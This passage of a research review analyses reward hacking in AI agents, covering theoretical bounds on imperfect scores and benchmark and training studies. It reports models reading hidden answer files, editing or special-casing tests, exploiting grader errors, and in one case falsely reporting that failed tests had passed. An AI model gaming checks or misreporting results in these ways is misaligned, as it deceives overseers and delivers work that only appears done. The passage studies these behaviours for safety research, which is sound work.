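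The paper proves that avoiding catastrophe requires the score to contain at least D/a bits of information about what people want. Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, and D grows as the result of pursuing a random goal gets worse. Suppose a random goal gives a value of 0.01 and anything below 0.5 is catastrophic, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If a is one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on a, which nobody has measured.

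The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but argue that the bound stays just as large only if similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together. If an agent that can't reach one safe state of the grid can usually reach another like it, far less information may be enough. They also prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing some imperfect score with some limited amount of pressure gives better results than not optimizing, but the proof doesn't show how to find that amount.

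### Qualities that the score leaves out

Quality can also fall when a score records some of the things people value but omits others that compete for the same resources, even without measurement errors or lucky extremes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case.

In their example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People value the sum of all four, but the system's score counts only the first two. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1 for each attribute the score counts and 7 for each one it omits, then moves resources evenly from the omitted pair to the counted pair.

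| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity raises revenue by about seven times as much. In the second row the gain equals the loss, and in the third it is only a seventh of the loss. By then, returns have diminished so far that the trade is clearly bad, but the system keeps making it because the score does not penalize lost diversity.

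Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove when the resulting harm becomes arbitrarily large for every incomplete score. Large enough changes in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns in every attribute help produce these conditions. In the example, attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage.

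The result depends on competition for resources. It assumes that a gain in one attribute must eventually cause a loss in another, and an improvement that makes a program both faster and cheaper to run breaks that assumption.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. In the example, this would protect users but prevent any improvement, because revenue and engagement can only grow at the expense of diversity and well-being. Another remedy is to revise the score as the system works, here by adding diversity and well-being before they fall below 5. This works only if people notice in time and the system doesn't prevent the revision.

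### Tools that multiply faster than checks

Wang and Huang apply a similar idea to AI agents. In their model, people give each quality of the agent's work a weight w, and the evaluation rewards the qualities it checks with a weight r. The agent behaves as if the weights were

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality the evaluation checks, and
- (1 − λ)w for one it doesn't,

where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than what people really want, drives the agent.

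Suppose people value a program's speed and its readability equally, with w = 1 for both, and the evaluation checks only speed, with r = 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives speed a weight of 1 and readability a weight of 0.5. If the agent has 10 units of effort, and e units spent on either quality return ln(1 + e), the ideal division is 5 and 5, but the agent spends 7 on speed and 3 on readability. If λ is 0.9, it spends only 0.1 on readability. In both cases, the agent neglects readability without changing anything outside the program.

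Wang and Huang's first proposition is that such an agent never spends more than the ideal effort on an unchecked quality, and that the result is worse for people than the ideal. Their proof of the first part works, but the second part requires the ideal plan to spend some effort on every quality. If readability were worth so little that even the ideal plan ignored it, neglecting it would do no harm.

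Their second proposition concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check (whether the agent uses it properly), and each interacting pair of tools adds another. Wang and Huang assume that a constant fraction of all pairs interact, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

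The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the axiom. Suppose evaluators can check five qualities per tool. The table compares the case where 10% of all pairs of tools interact with the case where each tool interacts with 10 others, however many tools there are.

| Tools | Qualities if 10% of pairs interact | Share checked | Qualities if each tool interacts with 10 others | Share checked |
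|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 595 | 84% | 600 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 10% | 6,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 5,009,500 | 1% | 60,000 | 83% |

At 100 tools, counting interactions would not distinguish the two worlds. Wang and Huang defend the axiom by pointing out that tools with no interactions would offer no advantage over single tools. This rules out zero interactions, but not a fixed number per tool. Simon's observation that most things are only weakly connected favours the second world. But an agent with a terminal can pass the output of almost any program to almost any other, and chains of three or more tools could create further qualities that the model doesn't count.

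Wang and Huang also consider using one evaluator to judge the whole result, but object that a single score covers only one quality. A single score can depend on many qualities, however. The total value in the recommender example depends on four, and an agent that maximized it would have no reason to neglect any of them. The difficulty is building a score that responds correctly to all four.

The paper also claims that distortion grows as coverage shrinks. Its first proposition doesn't establish this, and the model contains a counterexample. If the evaluation checks nothing, each of the agent's weights is the ideal weight multiplied by 1 − λ, so the agent still divides its effort ideally. Given the axiom, the proposition about coverage is proved, but the claim that hacking becomes more severe without bound is not.

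### A conjectured threshold for acting on the evaluator

So far, the evaluation in this model stays fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will also put effort into making the evaluation worse. Capability in the model is the total effort available, so the threshold is the amount of effort at which the agent would start using the evaluator as a lever outside the task.

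A second conjecture is that, just above the threshold, a more capable agent may leave people worse off, because the harm from weaker evaluation could exceed the value of the extra work.

Wang and Huang present both as conjectures and give only a partial proof. They assume that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, which may not hold if evaluators improve too. They also assume that the payoff from manipulation grows with capability. If it shrank in proportion to the return on work, there might be no switch, as in the earlier model where the two returns keep a constant ratio. They have not shown in general that the advantage of manipulation keeps rising, so an agent might start manipulating at one level of capability and stop at a higher one.

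Wang and Huang use "degrading the evaluation" to mean producing work that is harder to assess, such as a program so long and tangled that reviewers miss its faults. They explicitly exclude changes to the evaluator's code. An agent that can edit the timer has a different lever, with its own required effort and return, and may start using it at a much lower level of capability.

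## Experiments that make the intended solution harder or the shortcut dearer

If an AI agent weighs honest work against a shortcut, it should cheat more often when the work becomes harder and less often when the shortcut takes more effort. Researchers have tested this on already trained models by varying the difficulty of either the work or the shortcut, keeping the other as constant as they could, and counting how often the models cheated.

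### Puzzles with a file system

The most direct test is in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Its researchers took text versions of games such as Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. On its own, such a game is a closed domain. The researchers opened it by giving the agent a simulated file system. If G is the set of moves in the game and F is the set of file commands, the agent can now choose any action in

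G ∪ F.

F includes commands for listing, reading, moving and decrypting files. The rule for winning stays the same, but a file command can now affect the result, because one file contains the answer. Another contains the game's source code, including a bug the researchers planted. The software records every command, so the researchers don't have to interpret an agent's behaviour to know whether it opened the answer file.

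One experiment made three puzzles harder in five steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order.

| Puzzle | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
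| Tower of Hanoi | Discs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the tiles | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus) each played ten games of every puzzle at every level, 750 games in all. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each rate comes from only ten games, and a model that hacks half the time could easily hack in as few as three or as many as seven of them, so the agreement across models and puzzles is more convincing than any single rate.

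In Tower of Hanoi, adding discs made the intended solution much longer relative to the shortcut. Moving n discs within the rules takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The bug lets the player put larger discs on smaller ones, which reduces the minimum to 2n − 1. It therefore saves two moves with three discs (5 instead of 7) and 114 moves with seven discs (13 instead of 127).

In Wordle, a lower guess limit reduces the budget for honest play but leaves each guess as informative as before. In the earlier model, a smaller budget made the lever less attractive. But file commands don't count as turns in these games, so an agent with two guesses can read the answer as easily as one with six. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the system files after reasoning that it was unlikely to deduce the word with its one remaining guess.

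These hack rates combine reading the answer file, which uses an outside lever, with exploiting the bug, which an agent can do through moves in the game itself. Agents also learned about the file system from the prompt, which did not mark any files as off limits, so some may have thought they were allowed to look.

In two-player games, agents could read or change their opponent's instructions. They did so about as often when told the opponent was very weak as when told it was cutting-edge, although honest play should be less likely to win against a stronger opponent. The opponent was really another copy of the same model, so the agents' behaviour may depend more on the difficulty they encounter than on the difficulty they are told about.

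### Hiding the answer

The researchers also varied how hard the shortcut was to reach, using Wordle with only the answer file available. They ran each model 30 times at each of six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the agent had to list its home folder to see the file. Further levels put the file deeper among decoys, and the last encrypted it and kept the key in a separate folder. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach.

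Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no run at any other level. Listing a folder takes one command and uses no turns, so the extra effort can hardly explain a fall from 100% to 0%. It is more likely that these models didn't look for a lever, so they had no alternative to compare with honest play. They may also have taken the location in the prompt as permission to open the file.

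Discovering the shortcut also seems to matter over several games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, remembering the earlier games in a series. They often played several games before their first hack, but a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. A simpler explanation than the researchers' description of hacking as "addictive" is that the agent has to find the file only once, after which cheating takes only a command or two. Some of the effect probably also comes from differences between runs, since a model that hacks once in a series is more likely to have been inclined to cheat in that series anyway.

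The effort a shortcut takes also matters during training. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models took longer to learn to exploit a loophole when using it required more calculation.

### More work with the same shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) changed the difficulty of both the intended solution and the shortcut on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The hard version of each task had up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls (commands or programs that the agent runs), up from 12.

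All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions, and their average hack rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never cheated on the standard versions, cheated in 1.8% of the hard ones. Chance could explain that increase, but it probably doesn't explain increases in all 13 models. Thaman designed the hard versions to leave the available shortcuts unchanged. But they contained more decoy files, which Thaman elsewhere lists among the material agents might exploit, so the shortcuts may not have stayed exactly the same.

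In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method took about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 found the grader's index and copied the answers from it in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder containing the index, o3 solved the task honestly. It had already been able to do the work, which supports the earlier conclusion that the relative effort of the two methods matters more than saturation.

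Thaman tested four protections together: varying file names or contents, checking intermediate steps, protecting the grader and restricting access to files. They reduced the hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Some of the drop in hacking is automatic, because an agent can't read a file that is no longer there. Varying the files alone, which mostly makes shortcuts harder to use, lowered the hack rate only to 5.2%.

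The pattern also appears in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which gave eight models the same 20 coding tasks. More of the models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. The tasks differed in other ways too, so difficulty may not be the cause. If difficulty does matter, a falling hack rate on familiar tasks isn't very reassuring, because cheating may have moved to harder ones, as *EvilGenie* (2025) warns.

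### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made programming tasks impossible to solve honestly by changing the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function rejects 7. One version of each task changes a single expected result, and another adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

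The benchmark uses 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained puzzles. Agents could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. They were able to edit the tests, but their instructions forbade it and told them to stop and explain if a test was faulty. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as cheating.

On the software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. GPT-5's rate was 76% on projects where a single expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% on the puzzles with the same kind of fault. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer it required, or that counted its own calls so that it could return two different answers for the same input.

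Honest work can't pass these tasks, so an optimizer aimed only at passing would cheat whenever it could. The models often didn't cheat, even though they could have. The experiment measures how willing a model is to cheat when honest work can't succeed, but it has no point at which falling returns would favor switching from honest work to cheating, because the return on honest work is zero from the start.

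Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which seems to contradict the other experiments. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating agent has to understand the code, which takes longer in a difficult project. On this explanation, a harder task also makes the shortcut harder. The scoring may also contribute, because it counts only cheats that work, so an agent that tries to cheat on a hard task but fails one of the other tests doesn't add to the rate.

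Allowing several submissions increased the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, perhaps because agents turned to cheating after honest attempts failed. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help had a much larger effect. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option seems to have worked by giving the models a reason to stop looking for a way to pass, since it made the tests no easier to pass honestly.

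Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure what people expect. The agent may repair a contradictory test and openly report the change, which is different from secretly faking success. ImpossibleBench's instructions forbid changes to the tests, which makes such a repair less excusable but doesn't make every pass equally deceptive.

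### Giving honest methods more data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) varied how much agents could gain from honest work by changing the amount of data. Seven agents built statistical models on datasets of 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows and tried to improve their score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the results on hidden data without the shortcut.

In one task, groups of rows come from the same source, such as a single device. The value to predict depends partly on 50 measurements and partly on a source-specific offset that the measurements don't reveal. With the proportions the researchers chose, even a perfect model of the measurements has a typical error of about 0.77 standard deviations. Averaging the known values from the same source reduces this to about 0.50. The hidden data come from new sources, so this shortcut fails there.

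The judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate fell as the dataset grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Honest modelling is very hard with the smallest dataset, which in the task above has only 20 different sources from which to learn the effects of 50 measurements.

But more data also made some shortcuts harder. In another task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can be expected to score above 50%. With 20 test rows, luck typically moves a score by 11 percentage points, and an agent that tries many models will soon find one that looks good. With 20,000 test rows, luck moves it by about a third of a point. In a third task, the agent can copy values from almost identical training rows, but it has to find those rows without labels to identify them.

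Averaging by source is easy at every dataset size because each row names its source. In that task, the hack rate did not fall as the dataset grew. Prasad and colleagues think agents kept using the shortcut because it was still the easiest way to get a high score. We would expect this if agents compare returns, since no amount of data lets the honest method match the shortcut's error. This result also means the overall decline isn't clear evidence that making honest work easier reduces cheating.

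Agents cheated least on the coin-flip task, in 16.3% of judgments, compared with 82.5% when they could average by source and 72.5% when they could copy from similar rows. If only the return on honest work mattered, the coin-flip task should have had the most cheating. But its most direct shortcut was to copy the test labels, which the instructions prohibited. Averaging by source and copying from similar rows are ordinary statistical methods, and an agent might use them without realising that they would fail on new data. The judges could count such a run as reward hacking even if the agent hadn't intended to cheat. These methods also use only the task's own data and code, so they are closer to the program that skips necessary checks than to the altered timer.

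### Hard tasks and shrinking gains

The argument about diminishing returns concerns an agent that has already made progress, but the harder tasks in these experiments were hard from the start. A Wordle player with two guesses, for example, never had many easy gains to use up. The experiments support the idea that agents respond to how hard honest work is compared with a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is easy to find, but they don't show agents switching to one after a long period of successful work.

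Prasad and colleagues' early trials came closer to that situation. They used autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent repeatedly changes how a small language model trains and keeps the changes that help. They tried five agents and saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results and set unreachable targets. They suggest that one reason is that an agent can keep making small legitimate changes indefinitely. This is modest evidence against the prediction that agents switch to shortcuts when gains become small. But there were few runs, and nobody had planted a shortcut, so small changes may have been the best option the agents knew.

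A direct test would give an agent a task on which it can make steady progress, keep a shortcut equally accessible throughout, and compare the gains from its last honest steps with those from its earlier ones. Agents in BaitBench were already told to log the score of each experiment, so researchers could use such logs to check whether an agent took a shortcut only after its honest improvements had slowed.

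Planted shortcuts also limit what these experiments can show. The Wordle answer file was usually a few commands away, and reading it reliably helped, whereas an agent in a real company might spend hours investigating a possible lever that turns out to be useless. Hack rates from planted shortcuts are therefore better evidence of whether a model will use an available lever than of when it would find one. Thaman's benchmark is more realistic in this respect because its standard set-up copied the common practice of keeping grading files where agents can read them, with no extra weaknesses planted.

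### What instructions change

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling agents to follow the rules reduced hacking, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but neither eliminated it. Pressure had surprisingly little effect. The researchers told some agents that they would be rewarded or punished, and others that another model would replace them if they lost. Comparing returns can explain the small effect, because if a win becomes ten times as valuable whether or not the agent hacks, hacking gains no advantage over the intended solution. But it can't explain why Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure.

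Precise instructions mattered much more in ImpossibleBench. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in as many as 92% of tasks when its only instructions were to write the function and not change the tests. It cheated in 1% when its instructions were to stop if it found a faulty test and not to shape its code to pass. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. In the software projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

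None of these prompts changed the tests or made them easier to pass, so a model optimized only to pass the tests would have behaved the same way under every prompt. The earlier equations would need a penalty for disobeying instructions, or a different objective that includes following them, to describe what the models did.

The warning in BaitBench had a much smaller effect, with reward hacking falling only from 60.2% to 54.0%. It told agents that improvements from leaked or duplicated data didn't count, and that they should discard and report them. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8, possibly by chance. Among matched runs that cheated both with and without the warning, the share of agents that called their method invalid rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it, but they still submitted the result. BaitBench's basic instructions told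 agents to keep experimenting until somebody interrupted them, whereas the strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench told them when to stop.

Specific prohibitions may work better than general warnings. In another of their early trials, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to improve a small language model's benchmark score. The agents cheated in none of the four runs where the prompt included rules such as a ban on training with the test data. They cheated in four of the five runs without those rules, but the runs also differed in length and in the model being improved.

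Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or asking models to do their own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work. In a chess experiment, cheating fell sharply when the instruction was to demonstrate chess ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess algorithms. This strengthens the earlier doubt about how the models in Palisade's chess study understood their task.

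### Cheating after repeated failure

In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and the checking program rejected seven of its attempts. The model found a colleague's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at them, and opened the file with its next command. This is hard to describe as a settled decision that the shortcut offered a better return. Repeated failure may change a model's behaviour in some other way.

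In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in models' activations, the numbers a neural network calculates as it processes text. They had models write short stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of story gave a direction they call "task badness". As they then told a model that its program had failed its tests more and more times, its activations moved further in this direction, levelling off after about ten failures.

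In one experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B worked through ImpossibleBench tasks. In the ten turns before a run's first hack, task badness rose on average from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs that didn't cheat. After the hack, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks, but it stayed high in honest runs that kept failing.

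No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs that never cheated also reached the level at which others did. The rise within a run was a better but still imperfect guide. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run would show the larger rise about 77% of the time.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether the state caused cheating by adding or subtracting the direction while the model worked, a method called steering. On one impossible task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting an amount equal to a quarter of the activations' size reduced this to 39%. On another task, adding the same amount raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

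Under moderate steering, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer than it did without steering. The return on those fixes was zero either way, so a comparison of returns can't explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that failure can also lead to cheating in some other way, perhaps by making a model less willing to persist.

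Subtracting the direction for desperation also reduced cheating, to 64%, and even subtracting one for nostalgia reduced it to 83%, so part of the effect may not be specific to task badness. The moderate dose was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, which suggests that the state accounts for only part of ordinary cheating. Twice that dose stopped cheating completely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed, which would make such an agent dangerous to rely on.

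Other models behaved differently. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not they led to cheating. On programming problems with a planted function that returned the answer, subtracting the task badness direction lowered the hack rate from 18.7% to 4.0%. But one of two random directions lowered it further, to less than 1%, apparently by making the model reason longer and solve more problems honestly.

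Google's Gemma-4-31B behaved more like Qwen on ImpossibleBench, and subtracting the direction reduced its cheating from 42% to 20%. The subtraction made no clear difference on a CheatBench task in which Gemma could copy a competitor's work. Gemma's reasoning didn't clearly treat opening the competitor's file as wrong, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives cheating only when a model represents its action as breaking a rule.

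## The order in which training and evolution find outside levers

If an optimizer turns to outside levers only when the easy gains inside a task are gone, a long record of its progress should show improvement within the task first and outside levers later. Researchers have such records for AI training, evolution inside a computer chip and living bacteria. Some show this order, but in others the outside levers came first or appeared alongside improvement within the task.

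### Hacking, honest work, then hacking again

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for their problem. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test.

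The prompt never suggested tampering with the tests, but an answer could include code that replaced the function that ran them. A model could therefore earn full marks by writing a test function that only printed a success message. Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds.

| Training steps | What the model mostly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Replaced the tests with tests of its own | Its solutions usually failed them |
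| About 10 to 25 | Left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems | It solved few of them |
| From about 25 | Replaced the tests with code that could not fail | Full marks |

The early attempts failed because the models wrote real tests. Phi-4-mini, for example, had to write a function that checks whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. It wrote a test whose expected answer for "abc" and "abdc" was "no", although inserting one letter turns the first into the second. By step 100, its test function just printed "All tests pass".

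After training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of a separate set of problems when it could replace the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9%. When they couldn't replace the tests, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9%, while copies that had trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

The simple argument fits only the second half of this history, when the models returned to hacking after a period of honest work. They were already replacing the tests at the first step. The copies trained without access show that honest work could still have improved the models' results considerably when they gave it up. But it was bringing too little reward at the time, and the models had meanwhile become better at hacking.

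The early rewrites may not have been attempts to cheat, although Wu and Tang call them failed hacking. Programmers often add a few tests to their code, and a language model may do so out of habit. Training would then have discouraged the habit while the added tests lost marks, and would later have reinforced the rare versions that couldn't fail. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like. Simple selection among varied answers could also explain the change.

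### A limit on rewarded honest answers

To find out what caused the return to hacking, Wu and Tang first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. Easier problems may also make it easier for a model to write tests that its own solution passes, so the change could have affected the outside lever as well as the work of solving problems.

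The other intervention avoids this difficulty. Wu and Tang limited the number of correct answers that could influence each training step to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10, out of 256 in total. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. The limit did not make the problems harder or the tests easier to replace.

In the earlier model of effort, this lowers the return on honest work and leaves the return on the lever, k, unchanged. Under the strictest limit, an eleventh correct answer in a step adds nothing, so the limit creates saturation artificially. The result supports the claim that falling returns on honest work make the switch happen earlier. This is the most direct causal test of that claim, because the experiments on difficulty in the previous section usually changed several things at once and tested models whose training had finished.

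The experiment differs from the situation in the argument. The researchers imposed the scarcity from the start, whereas in the argument it arises from the optimizer's own progress. The models were also small, and a single print statement was enough to defeat the tests. Wu and Tang deliberately made this possible so that hacking would be easy to observe. Finally, hacked answers make up more of what this kind of training reinforces simply because each update contains fewer correct answers, not because the training involves weighing one plan against another.

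### A grader's mistakes alongside real improvement

In the next experiment, the models could not alter the grader, but they could gain reward from its mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each answer met, and its decisions determined the reward. A panel of three stronger models also graded the answers, but their grades did not affect the training.

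The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply in both medicine and science, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly accepted since the last check. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model being trained reached its best result at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

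Real gains therefore shrank while gains from the grader's mistakes continued, much as the simple argument predicts. But these mistakes already accounted for much of the new credit at the first measurement, so there was no switch from real gains to gains from mistakes. The kinds of mistake hardly changed either. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

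A rising share of mistakes can also be misleading, because it can occur without any increase in hacking. Suppose a model gains 100 new credits, 39 of them wrong. If the correct ones later fall from 61 to 21 and the wrong ones stay at 39, the share of wrong credits rises from 39% to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues report that training produced more of the same mistakes, so the number of wrong credits seems to have grown too. The later decline on HealthBench also suggests that a shortage of real gains doesn't fully explain the rising share.

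With a stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The HealthBench result was still improving at the end. Because the same model could improve further with a better grader, it had not reached the limit of honest progress at step 200. Training can only reinforce improvements that the grader detects, so a poor grader can make a task look saturated before it is.

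### Correct, hacked and rejected answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training with a faulty automatic checker shifts a model towards hacks, which are wrong answers that the checker accepts. They divide the model's possible answers into correct answers, hacks and answers that the checker rejects. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer and doesn't change during training.

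Let p be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). The reward depends only on p, so a hack raises it as much as a correct answer does.

For each population, let s be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make those answers more likely as quickly as possible. Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share q grows exactly when

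(s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + q|s_H − s_C|² > 0,

where C, H and R stand for correct, hacked and rejected. The first term is positive if whatever favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. Learning to present an answer in the required format, for example, might help hacks even more than it helps correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks that are already common supply more of the reward.

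The simplest model has three adjustable numbers, one for each population. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted answers, regardless of how much honest improvement remains possible. A model that starts with 10% correct answers and 5% hacks shifts towards correct answers, while one that starts with 5% correct answers and 10% hacks shifts towards hacks.

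Moya and colleagues simulated a simple learning system with different initial hacked shares. In larger models, the same parameters affect all three populations, so the threshold usually differs.

| Hacked share of accepted answers at the start | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|
| 10% | Rose |
| 30% | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | Fell throughout |

The other two runs show that a different starting mixture was enough to remove either the rise or the fall seen in the middle run. Someone who saw only the middle run might conclude that the system had run out of honest gains and then started hacking.

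Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. They first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

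The model could have learned the honest method. In another run, the researchers properly checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from hacks, and 95.2% of the answers were correct. Copying the hint had therefore become the model's main method long before it ran out of room to improve through honest work.

### What happens when the score itself runs out

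The same mathematics gives the speed of the shift. The logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at a rate of

p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + q|s_H − s_C|²].

If the expression in brackets stays the same, the shift is fastest when the checker accepts half of all answers, because p(1 − p) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at an acceptance rate of 90% and to about 0.01 at 99%. As the score approaches its maximum, the drift towards hacks slows, as does every other change that training makes. In the model with three adjustable numbers, the drift never stops completely, but each further change takes much longer.

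With a pass-or-fail score, how far training can still shift towards hacks therefore depends on how many answers already pass. If honest answers have stopped improving while most answers still fail, p is low and training can still move towards hacks. Wu and Tang's models were in this position after about 25 steps. If nearly every answer passes, training changes little, and the proportions of hacks and correct answers stay roughly the same.

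Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues observed the second situation in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One reward depended only on whether the model named the right decision. It reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect because every answer to the same question earned the same reward. The true quality of the explanations, on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.714. A reward based on true quality raised it to 0.871 on average, so the model still had much to learn.

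Another reward gave partial credit for citing enough reasons to justify the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features of a request when three had decided it. Its score rose to 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. This reward still gave different answers different scores, so training could optimize for it.

The factor p(1 − p) applies only to pass-or-fail scores, not to open-ended ones like running time.

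### Seekers that rode on boxes

Longer searches give other strategies more time to appear. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a virtual space with walls, ramps and movable boxes (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). They rewarded the hiders when all of them were out of sight and the seekers when any hider was visible. They gave no reward for using the objects. The agents began by running and chasing, and later developed more elaborate strategies.

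| Games played so far, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them in place |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters |

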